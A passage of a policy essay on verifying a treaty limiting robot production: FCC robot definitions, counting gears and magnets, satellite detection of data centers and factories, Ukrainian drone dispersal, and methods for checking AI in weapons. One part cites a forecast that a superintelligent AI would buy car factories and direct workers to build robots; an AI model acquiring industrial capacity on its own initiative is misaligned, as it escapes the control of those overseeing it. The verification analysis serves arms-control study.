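- operate at a distance from a human operator or supervisor
- weigh over 4.4 pounds, including any docking station
- carry a sensor that perceives its surroundings
- have a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second
- depend on software, on board or elsewhere, for functions such as navigation or remote control.

A good robot vacuum cleaner seems to meet the FCC's definition. Fixed industrial arms do not, nor do medical robots or drones, which have a separate entry on the list. Nearly all of the 5 million robots in the federation's count therefore fall outside the definition. Lawyers already expect disputes over borderline cases. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* warns companies about machines that are called "fixed" but are easy to move, and about systems partway between a vehicle and a robot.

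The FCC wrote its definition to control imports, and that definition would work poorly in a treaty. A state could store 100,000 humanoids without network modules, and none would count until someone plugged the modules in. A treaty would do better to define robots by features that are slow to change, such as joints, reach and payload, even if that brought some harmless machines under the limit.

The boundary of what to count is unclear for chips too, as the dispute over consumer graphics cards shows, but a robot, unlike an H100, can be assembled in a workshop. Galbot sells a wheeled, two-armed robot for factories and warehouses. A competent workshop could build something similar from two catalog arms, a cart and some cameras, and customs officers would have seen only the separate parts.

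Refitting raises the same difficulty with old machines. The FCC treats a changed robot as a new one. A maker that replaces a "logic-bearing" part in an approved model loses the approval, according to the certification company Nemko. In October 2026, the FCC granted its first waiver for hardware changes to an approved robot, as the law firm Wiley reports in *Covered List Roundup*. The FCC's rule gives treaty drafters a precedent for counting a refit as production. However, the FCC learns of a change because the manufacturer wants to keep selling the model, while an owner who fits a new controller to a ten-year-old arm has no reason to report it.

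### Where inspectors could count

Inspectors could count robots as manufacturers finish them, count the parts that go into them, or look for signs of robots in use. Roland Berger's *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026) divides a humanoid into actuators (the units that move the joints), other motion parts, hands, a skeleton, sensors, computing, and batteries. Some of these parts come from a handful of specialists, while others can come from almost anywhere. The table is only a rough guide to the market.

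| Place to count | Suppliers | How much goes into other products |
|---|---|---|
| Final assembly of humanoids | Five makers ship about 85 percent, but China alone has over 150 humanoid companies | None |
| Strain-wave gears (compact, precise gears for joints) | A few large makers, led by Harmonic Drive Systems in Japan and Leaderdrive in China, and many small ones | A minority, to chipmaking tools, medical devices and satellites |
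| Planetary roller screws (which turn rotation into a strong push) | Perhaps a dozen established makers, mostly Western, and a growing number in China | Most of it, to aircraft, presses and machine tools |
| Electric motors | Hundreds at least | Nearly all |
| Rare-earth magnets | Many companies, with about nine-tenths of output in China | Nearly all, to cars, wind turbines and electronics |
| Onboard processors | A few main designers, including Nvidia and Qualcomm | Most of it, to cars, drones and cameras |

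Final assembly is the best place to start counting. Inspectors at the gates of a few dozen plants could count most of the world's humanoids as they leave. For industrial robots in China, inspectors could also check almost half of a Chinese declaration against sales records in Japan and Europe, because foreign companies supplied 159,000 of the 354,000 robots installed there in 2025.

Unlike AI chips, robots can be assembled without a clean room or a machine that only one company can build, so a manufacturer could hide output by shipping kits of parts to another building for assembly. Shipment figures also miss robots that manufacturers keep for their own use. Counterpoint Research says that Tesla and Figure AI have aggressive plans for production lines that use robots. If they use their own robots on those lines, the robots most relevant to a limit on robots building robots will not appear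 in sales records.

Counting parts could expose such a line, provided the parts have few other uses. Strain-wave gears look the most promising. Suppose a humanoid needs 14 of them and a small six-axis arm needs six. A supplier that sells 1.4 million gears in a year has sold enough for 100,000 humanoids, about 233,000 arms, or some mix of the two. The gear count therefore gives only an upper limit on the number of robots. For a closer estimate, inspectors would have to follow each batch to its buyer and check what the buyer built. Designers can also switch to ordinary planetary gearboxes, which many more companies make and some humanoids already use.

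Roller screws have the same weakness to a greater degree, because a humanoid can be built without them. Counting motors wouldn't work, because a factory that makes them for electric bicycles or washing machines could supply a secret robot plant without a noticeable change in its output.

Rare-earth magnets would be a poor basis for counting humanoids, even though China dominates production, because humanoids would use so little of the world's supply. If each humanoid contains 3 kilograms of magnets, 100,000 of them would need 300 tonnes, out of a world output of more than 200,000 tonnes a year. A 1 percent error in accounting for that output would be at least 2,000 tonnes, enough for over 600,000 humanoids, which is more than ten times as many as all makers shipped in 2025 and the first nine months of 2026. Magnet records could still help investigate a single suspicious buyer. China began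 to require export licenses for some rare-earth magnets in April 2025, and Elon Musk said that month that Beijing wanted assurances that Tesla's magnets would not be used in weapons.

Fewer companies design onboard processors than make motors or magnets, and the processors carry electronic identities. A register could track them to a robot maker, as a chip register would track an H100 to a data center, but most of them go into products that no robot treaty would cover. Inspectors would also miss any robot that ran on a cheap controller and took its instructions from a computer elsewhere.

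Inspectors can't track robots by counting a single part, the way they can track data centers by counting AI chips. Counting several parts together might work better. A plant that buys strain-wave gears, force sensors and robot hands in matching proportions is probably building robots, even if it claims to make something else. To hide these purchases, the plant would need to falsify the accounts of several suppliers at once, some of them abroad.

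### Records that already exist

Regulators could start with the serial numbers that makers put on their robots. A chip's identity can be built into its silicon, but a robot is made of replaceable parts, and the arm, the controller and the base may each have a number. Regulators would have to choose which part counts as the robot, as vehicle registries do with a car's chassis. Otherwise an owner could use spare parts to turn one registered robot into two with the same registration.

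Leasing and maintenance create better records than sales do, because the maker continues to deal with the machine after delivery. Counterpoint expects dedicated platforms to manage and maintain leased humanoids. A leasing company has to know where its robots are and whether they work. Orders for spare parts also create records. A depot that has declared 200 robots but orders replacement gears for 500 would have to explain the difference. An army or a large manufacturer could avoid creating these records by buying its robots outright and repairing them itself.

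Many robots also send data to their makers over the internet. Wireless Estimator's *FCC adds foreign-made robots, power inverters to covered list* mentions a four-legged robot that connected to a cloud service in China and later turned up on networks at MIT, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Waterloo. A maker could use such connections to estimate how many of its robots are switched on and where they are. These estimates would be weak evidence of compliance with a treaty, because an owner can hide a robot by disconnecting it from the network. The same article describes a flaw that gives attackers full control of several Unitree models, which would probably let them change the data the robots send.

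Counting robots remotely also faces a political obstacle. American security agencies cited remote access as a reason for the ban, warning that foreign powers could use robots to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots", according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026). A channel that let foreign inspectors count robots would look much like the one those agencies want to close. A device that sends only a robot's identity and location might avoid this problem, but someone would have to design it and persuade both sides that it did nothing else.

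Customs records raise fewer objections. China exported 11.32 billion yuan ($1.675 billion) of robots with their own customs listing to 148 countries in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Each shipment should also appear in the importing country's records, so inspectors could compare the two. But these records would not cover robots that stay in China, where most new industrial robots are.

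The FCC's rule has created the most detailed record of what goes into a robot, though not for every maker. A company that wants an exemption for a foreign-made robot must apply to the US Department of War by January 1, 2028. The application, as Steptoe describes it, has to include:

- a detailed bill of materials
- the country of origin of every component, the design, the software and the firmware
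- the places where the company makes, assembles and tests the robot
- the share of its supply chain in each country, by value and by production volume
- any supplier that is the only source of a part.

A treaty inspectorate would want almost exactly this list. The bill of materials shows how many gears or motors one robot of each model needs. Inspectors need that figure to convert a flow of parts into a number of robots, and they don't have it. They could use the entry on sole suppliers to decide which suppliers to monitor.

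As a register, though, it has large gaps. Only companies that seek an exemption have to disclose anything, and they disclose it to a US government department, not to an international body. The rule covers models rather than individual robots, so a maker can sell any number of an approved model without a new approval. It leaves out models that the FCC had already authorized and anything the federal government buys, according to the fact sheet from the FCC (2026). American-made robots are also exempt if domestic parts make up more than 65 percent of the cost of components. The United States would therefore have good records on some Chinese robots but poor records on American ones, which China would mainly care about as a treaty partner.

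Parts have also been hard to trace under FCC rules. Since October 13, 2026, the FCC has barred devices that contain certain logic-bearing parts from companies named on the Covered List, and it soon stopped the sale of two products with parts from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. *Covered List Roundup* notes that manufacturers have no central list of the companies whose parts trigger the ban. They have to work out for themselves who owns their suppliers, and some will make honest mistakes.

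### What a 1 percent error could hide

A material balance for robots would work like the one for chips. Suppose China starts a year with 2,300,000 registered industrial robots, installs 350,000 more and reports scrapping 60,000. Inspectors should find 2,590,000. If they find 1 percent fewer, about 26,000 robots are missing, slightly more than Germany installed in 2025.

If a large car plant uses 2,000 robots, the 26,000 missing robots could equip 13 such plants. But the secret plants would also need buildings, power, materials and people (or very good software), and the missing robots would add only 1 percent to what China could already do openly.

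Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to China since 2022. If the world stock is 15 million H100-equivalents, China's share is 1.5 million, and the same 1 percent error would miss 15,000 of them, the same shortfall as in the earlier chip example. Those chips could exceed the limit in MIRI's draft treaty within two days and complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about five months. The world stock has grown a lot since January, so a 1 percent error would now miss more chips.

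A missing chip is more dangerous than a missing robot, at least at first. Once a state has trained a forbidden model, it can copy the model onto every chip it owns, including registered ones, but it has to build each additional robot.

Growth could eventually change this. If the 26,000 missing robots went into factories that doubled the number of robots every year, the pace that Davidson and Hadshar tentatively suggest for the first doubling, the hidden fleet would take six to seven years to match the declared one, giving inspectors many chances to notice. If the count were off by 10 percent, it would take a little over three years. An error that large is possible when the stock estimate rests on an assumption about how long robots last.

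The balance can also add up and still be wrong. In the example, the owners reported scrapping 60,000 robots. If they scrapped only 34,000 and sent the other 26,000 to a secret plant, inspectors would still find all the robots they expected. Owners could falsify chip accounts in the same way, but a chip is easy to crush in front of a witness. A two-tonne industrial arm can be resold or stripped for useful parts, and is often reused in a smaller factory. Inspectors would have to see the machines destroyed, or at least collect the parts that are hardest to replace.

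A 1 percent error in counting humanoids is harmless today. Makers shipped about 55,000 in 2025 and the first nine months of 2026, so the error would hide about 550 robots, most of them better suited to entertainment than to assembly. Gasgoo reports that IDC expects shipments to exceed 750,000 by 2030. One percent of that would be 7,500 robots in a single year, more than either AgiBot or Unitree shipped in 2025.

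## What can be seen of a robot factory from outside?

A register misses every robot built in an undeclared plant, so other states would also have to look for such plants from outside. Researchers with no government access already find and measure large AI data centers, but a robot factory gives outside observers much less evidence.

### How observers measure data centers

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or a factory in satellite images. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so rows of cooling units with fans stand on the roof or around the building. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows beside it. A substation connects the site to the grid.

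The cooling units also show roughly how much power the site can use. Epoch AI counts and measures the fans, then estimates how much heat the units can remove. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, this gave 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can still cause a large error. Epoch AI once got an implausible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building because its analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

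The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia where moving fans left colored smears in satellite images, a sign that the cooling was running. In March 2026, water vapor was visible above one building but not above its neighbor, which still had a crane over it, so Epoch AI concluded that the neighbor was not yet fully operational.

Images can also contradict an owner's statements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its developer's press releases. The developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. In Memphis, photographs from an airplane showed 35 gas turbines at a site where xAI had been offered permits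 for 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. Treaty inspectors would similarly hope to use images to expose violations and get them corrected.

Finding a site is harder than measuring it. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (plausible range 30 to 79 percent). Some of the gap is deliberate, since the database focuses on large, recent sites and on the United States. But Epoch usually starts its search from a news story, a company announcement or a building permit, and a secret site would have none of these. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. Governments have better satellites and their own intelligence, so they would presumably do better than either group.

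### Three sites compared

The Memphis data center, Colossus 1, occupies a former Electrolux appliance factory. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, the conversion began in April 2024, and the site had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s by early September. Because the building already existed, the clearest signs of its new purpose were the cooling units and substations outside. A company that converted an old appliance factory to build robots would have little reason to add either.

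Xiaomi's phone plant in Beijing is a good example of an autonomous factory. It has 11 production lines and can make up to 30,000 phones a day, according to Yicai's *Xiaomi Starts Mass Producing Phones at New USD330 Million Smart Factory*. *Inside Xiaomi’s near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Huy Duc, 2026) reports that the lines run around the clock with few people present. The humanoid maker 1X builds robots at a plant in California (eWeek, *1X Opens US Factory, Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in First Year*, 2026). More than 200 people work there, according to Humanoid.guide's *1X details NEO humanoid robot factory as output targets rise*.

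In the table, the power, cooling and delivery entries for the two factories are rough estimates, as is the number of staff in Memphis.

| | Data center (Colossus 1, September 2024) | Autonomous factory (Xiaomi, Beijing) | Robot-building line (1X, California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | About 73,000 m² | 81,000 m² | 5,400 m² |
| Output | Computing from 100,000 H100-equivalents | Up to 30,000 phones a day | Up to 10,000 humanoids in the first year |
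| Power | About 180 MW | Perhaps 16 MW | Perhaps 1 MW |
| Cooling | Rows of large units outside | Ordinary industrial air conditioning | Ordinary air conditioning |
| Staff | Probably a few hundred | Few on the production floor | Over 200 |
| Deliveries | Few, once the chips are installed | A truckload or two of phones a day, plus parts | About two truckloads of robots a day, plus parts |

The 1X plant is about the size of a big supermarket. Agility Robotics planned a similar one in Oregon, with 6,500 m² of space and the capacity to make over 10,000 robots a year, according to Assembly Magazine's *Start-up to Open World's First Factory for Humanoid Robots* (2023). Agility expected to employ more than 500 people at full capacity, over twice as many as 1X has, so the number of people a plant employs is a poor guide to its output.

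Floor area is also a poor guide to how many robots a factory can make. Knutsson's *Humanoid robots hit mass production in China* describes a line that finishes a robot every 30 minutes and can make 10,000 a year. At that pace, 10,000 robots take 5,000 of the year's 8,760 hours. If the line ran without stopping, it could make about 17,500 robots a year in the same building.

Some autonomous factories build robots. For decades, Fanuc has used its own robots to build more robots in factories near Mount Fuji in Japan, at times with nobody on the production floor. The purpose of these factories is well known, but mainly because Fanuc tells its customers.

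### The power behind 100,000 chips and 10,000 robots

The estimate of 180 MW for the data center starts with the chip. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the other parts of its server bring that to about 1.22 kilowatts (kW) per chip. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for the rest of the computing equipment:

100,000 chips × 1.22 kW × 1.14 ≈ 139 MW

Cooling and electrical losses add to the power needed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts a whole facility's power at about 1.3 times that of its computing equipment. With every chip working at full power, the facility would therefore need roughly 180 MW, enough for about 180,000 American homes.

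Humanoid makers rarely publish their electricity use, so the estimate for the robot plant is cruder. If the plant uses 200 watts per square meter day and night, which is probably high for light assembly, its 5,400 m² draw about 1.1 MW. That comes to 9.5 million kilowatt-hours a year, or 950 for each of its 10,000 robots. One H100 in Memphis, including its share of the cooling, uses 950 kilowatt-hours in about three weeks.

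To match the data center's demand, a country would need about 170 such plants, making 1.7 million humanoids a year, some 30 times as many as all makers shipped in 2025 and the first nine months of 2026. Even if the estimate for the plant is five times too low, a search for unusual power demand would miss a humanoid industry several times the size of today's. (Making the parts takes more energy, but it happens elsewhere.)

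Data centers are also becoming harder to detect from outside, because newer ones need less power for the same computing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that a newer site in Memphis runs 1.1 million H100-equivalents on 946 MW of computing equipment, or 0.85 kW each, compared with 1.39 kW at Colossus 1. With those chips, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 85 MW, which is below the 100 MW level under which Epoch AI finds sites harder to track. The less efficient Huawei chips at Horinger would need about 210 MW for the same computing power.

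Small data centers are not much easier to detect from outside than robot factories. A site with 5,000 H100s, the size that Scher and Thiergart expect a cheating state might use, would draw about 9 MW, less than the estimated draw of Xiaomi's phone plant. Inspectors could still track the chips, but robots have no equally good part to track.

### Heat, grid records, customs and hiring

Thermal images show which buildings give off heat, and so which are probably in use. The midday sun can deliver about 1,000 watts to each square meter of a roof, so a robot plant that produces 200 watts per square meter of floor would be hard to pick out on a sunny day. Colossus 1 produces about 2,500. The contrast is better at night, but the thermal sensors on Landsat, the American survey satellites, record the ground in squares about 100 meters wide, and the 1X plant would fill half of one square. Sharper thermal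 cameras exist, and Epoch AI sometimes uses drone images to check whether a data center is running, but few governments would let a rival fly drones over their factories.

Grid records are excellent evidence of large data centers. A utility has to plan for a customer that wants 150 MW, and the Memphis utility marked the substations for Colossus 1 on a published satellite image. A utility would connect a 1 MW robot plant routinely. Hourly readings could show whether a plant works in shifts, but an autonomous factory that runs all night would have a flat load, like that of a data center or refrigerated warehouse. The state under suspicion would also control the records.

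Customs records can show that a company with no history in robotics has started importing precision gears or machine tools. They don't cover parts from domestic suppliers, which is a serious gap in China, where companies make every major part of a humanoid.

Hiring data may be the best of these clues, because few kinds of factory need people who can tune a walking robot. Investigators can also identify workers first and use them to trace factories. During the war in Ukraine, the Kyiv Independent identified more than 2,000 employees of Russian enterprises connected to drone production.

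Automation weakens this last clue. Suppose a plant replaces 200 workers with 200 robot arms. The parking lot empties, the job advertisements stop and the lights can go off. If each arm averages 1 kW, the plant's demand rises by 0.2 MW, and turning off the lights might save 0.05 MW. Neither change would stand out from the effect of a busy month or a hot summer. The data center in Memphis doesn't need many workers either, but its cooling units can still be seen from outside, and automating a factory adds no comparable sign.

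A robot factory may even look like a warehouse. The Federation of American Scientists advises that a large building at a data center site with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Truck traffic wouldn't settle whether a building is a factory or a warehouse. Xiaomi's automated warehouse in Wuhan moves more than 260 pallets an hour, according to Gizchina's *Xiaomi’s Wuhan "Dark Factory"* (2026), enough to fill eight or nine trucks. A plant making 10,000 humanoids a year would ship about 40 robots each working day.

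Satellites do much better with new construction. Xiaomi built an appliance factory in Wuhan on about 500,000 m² in 14 months (Peng, *Xiaomi's Wuhan smart appliance factory begins production after 14-month build*). Anyone with free satellite images could have followed the work, but they couldn't have told from the roof whether the lines inside would make air conditioners or robots. A review of 150 European arms sites found more than 7 million m² of new industrial space (Litnarovych, *Europe’s Biggest Weapons Boom Since the Cold War*). The reviewers started with the sites of 37 defense companies, so they already knew roughly what the buildings were for.

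### The plants that make the materials

The largest factories in a robot's supply chain are much easier to detect. Weather satellites can detect the heat of a big steelworks. A chip plant takes years to build and needs machines that very few companies sell. Battery factories can cover hundreds of thousands of square meters. Magnet plants are less conspicuous, but the mines and chemical works that supply their rare earths are easy to spot.

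All these plants mostly serve other industries. A million industrial arms weighing half a tonne each would contain 500,000 tonnes of metal, less than 0.03 percent of the world's yearly steel output. A million humanoids with 2-kilowatt-hour batteries would need as much battery capacity as about 30,000 electric cars. Robots would use so little of the plants' output that observers can see the plants without learning anything about robots.

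That would change if robots multiplied as fast as Davidson and Hadshar fear. At 3 kilograms of magnets each, 100 million humanoids would need 300,000 tonnes, which is more than the world now makes in a year. Their batteries would need the output of several very large plants. Unless designers found substitutes, a state could not build robots at that rate without expanding magnet and battery production enough for the growth to be visible by satellite. Rivals might notice late, though, because the first few million robots would have hardly any visible effect on that production.

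A material tied to one product is more useful. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that a carbon fiber plant in Tatarstan could supply 28,000 more drone bodies a year and raise Russia's output of Shahed-type attack drones by 78 percent by 2029. These figures came from leaked documents, and a photograph of the plant would not have shown them.

### What Ukraine's drone workshops show

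Ukraine has tested how far production can spread while an enemy is trying to find and bomb it. The country made only a few hundred drones in 2022 but some 2 million in 2024, and it expects to reach 7 million in 2026, according to Meduza's *Why Ukraine’s defense industry may have hit a ceiling* (2026). Fox News gives roughly 4 million for 2025. In October, the defense ministry said that deliveries to its procurement agency were almost 3.7 times those of the same period a year earlier, as Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reports. (That is a rise of 270 percent, despite the headline.)

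President Zelensky has given a much higher figure of 10 million drones a year, with a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). He may have meant capacity rather than output. Either way, the official figures differ by 3 million drones, and they come from a government that wants to advertise its production.

Much drone building happens in places a satellite analyst would not pick out. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2025) mentions garages, barns and spare rooms. *Ukraine's DIY drone makers are helping fighters on the front lines* (Beardsley, 2025) describes three people building drones at desks in a basement apartment in Kyiv. More than 1,300 companies share Ukraine's arms funding (Церковный, 2026, *Украинский оборонпром достиг предела роста из-за нехватки денег и кадров*), although not all of them make drones.

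Production has grown even though Russia has a strong motive to find these workshops. This is good evidence that outside observation alone can't stop the dispersed assembly of small machines. But Online.ua's *Ukraine's military-industrial complex uses "distributed production" model to counter Russian strikes* says that spreading work over many sites complicates logistics and makes production more expensive. Meduza adds that companies struggle to find space because property owners fear Russian strikes, and that some are moving production abroad. One of them, the ground robot maker Ark Robotics, has opened a plant in Estonia.

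Satellites can observe drone production when a state concentrates it at one site, as Russia has at the Alabuga zone in Tatarstan. *Russia built five more halls for the drones it assembles* (Zoria, 2026) reports that satellite images show five new production halls there. *Russia moves some Shahed production underground at Alabuga* (The New Voice of Ukraine) reports that satellite images also show Russia building underground workshops at the site, with about 42,000 m² of space.

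Humanoid production would be harder to disperse than production of small drones. A simple drone has four motors and a frame, and one person can assemble it at a desk. A humanoid has dozens of powered joints that must work together, and the Chinese production line that Knutsson describes takes each robot through 24 stages and 77 checks. A small team could still assemble humanoids from finished joints, at a higher cost and probably with more faults. The joints would mostly come from larger plants, where inspectors with access could count them.

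Heavy industrial arms could not be assembled in apartments, although ordinary machine shops could make some of the parts. The larger arms weigh a tonne or more, and their makers need castings, precise machining, cranes and room to test the finished product.

A state could spread out the assembly of robots that build other robots, but it would still have to concentrate their work, because they would operate for years in buildings with power and a steady supply of materials. Ukraine, by contrast, has no need to gather millions of small drones in one place, because an army uses up each one in a single flight. The factory where the robots worked might still look like any other from outside.

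The Ukrainian record may also make a treaty look harder to verify than it would be. Russia can't send inspectors into Ukrainian buildings, and most Ukrainians want the workshops to stay hidden. A treaty could give inspectors a right of entry, and some people who knew about a secret production line might disapprove of it.

### Five thousand false alarms

Analysts could combine these clues into one test and apply it to every factory in a country. Suppose the country has 100,000 plants that could house a robot-building line, and 10 break the treaty. Suppose also that the test catches 90 percent of violators and wrongly flags 5 percent of compliant plants, which would be impressive given how weak the clues are.

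| | Plants | Flagged by the test |
|---|---|---|
| Violators | 10 | 9 |
| Compliant plants | 99,990 | About 5,000 |

An alarm would raise the chance that a plant is a violator from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 560. That helps, but no government would accuse another on those odds, and inspectors would have to follow up 5,000 alarms to find nine violators.

There are far fewer large data centers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that 86 sites held an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power in September 2026. If a country had 500 sites worth checking, the same error rate would produce about 25 false alarms. The actual rate for data centers should be lower because their cooling equipment is distinctive.

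A second test of the same quality would cut the robot-factory alarms to about 250 and still catch eight of the violators, if its errors were independent of the first test's. With factories, the errors would often be related. An electric-car plant, for example, buys motors and magnets, hires robotics engineers and runs through the night, so several tests would probably flag it by mistake.

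## Can an inspector tell permitted automation from forbidden automation?

Inspectors inside a plant can learn a lot that satellites can't show. They can see at the end of a production line whether it makes washing machines or humanoid robots. To check a limit on production capacity, they may need little more than that and the line's speed. Limits on capability and use are harder to check, because inspectors have to know what the machines could do with other software and how they were used before the inspection.

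### What inspectors can learn from the machines

Industrial arms are highly dual use, since the same six-axis arm can weld car doors, fit motors into humanoids or lift missile casings. Inspectors can learn more from the equipment around the arm than from the arm itself. Grippers, component bins and the fixtures that hold the work usually suit one product, so they show what the line makes now. But a worker can change a gripper in minutes, and the company can keep fixtures for a second product in another building.

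Autonomy is harder to see, because an arm that repeats a fixed sequence of movements can look identical to one that uses AI to work out each movement from camera images. Inspectors could test an arm by moving a part ten centimeters out of place. An arm on a fixed program will close its gripper on empty air, while one with capable AI will adjust. Passing the test proves that the arm has the ability, but failing doesn't prove that it lacks it, because the operator could have loaded a fixed program before the inspection. Harack and colleagues make the same point about AI verification generally, that a state can easily demonstrate a capability it has but needs a great deal of evidence to show that it doesn't have one.

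After a device passes inspection, its owner can load new software that changes what it does without changing how it looks. With factory robots, the AI might not be in the building. If a data center elsewhere directs the robot arms, inspectors could examine every processor on the production floor and find nothing unusual.

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine because it has so many civilian uses. The paper suggests that states could still verify limits on military AI through intrusive inspections, limits on computing hardware, or limits on features visible from outside, such as size, weight and payload. A payload limit would rule out some uses of robots, since an arm too weak to lift ten kilograms can't lift a car door, whatever software it runs. But it wouldn't separate arms that assemble phones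 from arms that assemble small robots, because both need about the same strength.

A rule requiring human workers on every robot-building line looks easier to check because inspectors can count people, but a company could evade it by standing ten employees beside an autonomous line whenever inspectors arrive. Months of payroll and shift records would be harder to fake, though they wouldn't show whether those employees did any of the work.

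### How quickly could a car plant switch to robots?

An inspector's correct finding about a plant can also become wrong within a year if the plant is converted. Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that a company with superintelligent AI would probably buy car factories, or partner with their owners, and convert them to make robots. Factories already make millions of cars a year, and he thinks robots need similar components and materials. Besides humanoids, he expects the converted plants to make self-driving vehicles, mining and construction robots, and machine tools for the next round of factories. People could do much of the early work, with an AI watching through their phones and telling them where each part goes.

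Kokotajlo expects AI to learn to control robots very quickly and thinks building enough of them is the bigger bottleneck. He thinks a fully automated economy could in principle double every few weeks, because grass can grow that fast. The comparison shows that physics allows such growth, but it doesn't show how long it takes to refit a car plant.

History is a better guide to the first step. In January 1942, General Motors set up a division to build navy aircraft in five of its plants on the American East Coast. Its first fighter flew about seven months later. The division finished no more than a few dozen aircraft that year, but over 13,000 by the end of the war. It built two models that Grumman was already making, so it didn't have to design them, and Grumman helped it get started.

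In March 2020 General Motors began working with Ventec, a small maker of ventilators, and by mid-April it was delivering ventilators from an electronics plant in Indiana. It had made 30,000 by about the end of August. This was much faster than the aircraft conversion, probably because a ventilator is small, workers can assemble it at benches, and Ventec already had a finished design.

A car plant would be poorly suited to building humanoids. Its most expensive equipment stamps, welds and paints steel bodies, which humanoids don't have. The company could keep the building, power supply, loading bays and workforce, and perhaps some motor and battery lines, but it would need new tooling, test equipment and parts. A plant that switched from 200,000 cars a year to 200,000 humanoids with 14 strain-wave gears each would need 2.8 million gears a year, and its existing suppliers probably make few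 or none. Gear makers would have to expand first, which would give inspectors an early warning. A plant that makes car gearboxes already has precision machining, so it might convert to robot parts faster than an assembly plant could convert to whole robots.

The two General Motors cases suggest that a well-run company with a finished design could produce its first robots within one to eight months and large numbers within a year or two. A yearly inspection could miss the whole refit. Inspectors who came every three months would probably arrive while workers were still removing the old line. Superintelligent managers might be much faster, but no historical case can test that.

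Legal factory conversions could provide better figures. Tesla announced in January 2026 that it would end production of two car models in Fremont, California, and use the space to build its Optimus humanoid robots. A treaty inspectorate would want to know how long each stage of that work took and which stages were visible from outside.

### Four ways to prove what a machine's AI can do

Harack and colleagues examine four ways a state might prove that its mobile AI-enabled devices follow a rule. They concentrate on weapons because they want methods that work in the hardest case. All four face a conflict between transparency and security, since the evidence that reassures a rival may also help it in a war. Nearly any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it. This conflict also arose before AI, when Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared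 that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack his regime.

**Blocking the AI from certain functions.** A state could show that the AI in a weapon has no way to fire it. An inspector, perhaps from a neutral country, would study the design documents and then check actual weapons to confirm that every connection to the trigger passes through a switch under human control. This would reveal a lot about the weapon, so Harack and colleagues think states would be unlikely to agree. New software can't create a missing connection, but a technician could add one after the inspection. The owner could also have a distant computer send the firing signal in place of a person, though this would be less useful in battle because an enemy could jam the link.

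**Making the hardware too weak.** A state could instead show that a device's processor, memory, internal bandwidth or power supply can't support full autonomy, but this would reveal to its rival how good the electronics are. An update can't add memory, but it can make the software more efficient, so a processor too weak for autonomy today might be strong enough in three years. This method also fails if the device has a reliable connection to AI running elsewhere.

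**Checking which model is installed.** Inspectors would approve an AI model and then confirm that the device contains only that model. The device might calculate a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model, and inspectors would compare it with the approved model's fingerprint. Or the device's chips might be designed to run only licensed models. Inspectors would probably need to handle the device at a neutral site, and anyone who got hold of the device might steal a model stored without encryption.

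Of the four methods, this one addresses the software update problem most directly, but each legitimate update would need a new approval and a new check. The strictest version would permanently lock one encrypted model to one device. Armies would find this hard to accept because it would rule out updates. Harack and colleagues know of nobody who has built the necessary hardware, but they think several years of focused work might produce it if things go well.

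A chip could enforce simple rules about how its device is used, much as consumer GPS receivers shut down above certain speeds or altitudes so that they can't guide missiles. But an army is unlikely to want a weapon that might switch itself off in battle. It could also study the enforcement software, which would be on its own device, and learn to evade it.

The alternative is to keep a log and let a neutral body examine it later, perhaps years after a war. Until then, the device could send out cryptographic commitments to its log entries, in daily or weekly bundles that hide how many devices an army has. A software update couldn't change entries the device had already committed to, but it might make the device log false ones from then on, unless the recorder was separate from the software it monitored. This method needs no speculative technology, but nobody has a way to judge automatically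 whether an attack was lawful, so human examiners would have to read records of military operations.

Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules for AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort. For data center rules, the rating goes from "no" today to "yes" after the same effort. Better technology helps less with weapons because the main obstacle is how little states are willing to show each other.

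### Sealed records of attacks

The logging idea goes back at least to Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They point out that inspectors could easily verify a ban on all armed vehicles without crews, because most of these vehicles have no room for a crew. A ban on autonomous attacks that still allowed remote control would be much harder. They call it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous option, and expect states to reject such a search as too intrusive. They propose checking individual attacks afterwards:

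1. The operator and the responsible commander each have a personal code, perhaps stored on a physical key, without which the weapon won't work.
2. The control console records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands.
3. When the operator orders an attack, a "glass box", a recorder whose design is public, turns the record into a hash, the same kind of fingerprint that could identify an AI model. The box stores the hash with the time.
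4. A second glass box on the weapon stores the same hash and separately notes when the weapon fires.
5. Inspectors visit periodically to collect the hashes and check the boxes. The state keeps the records.
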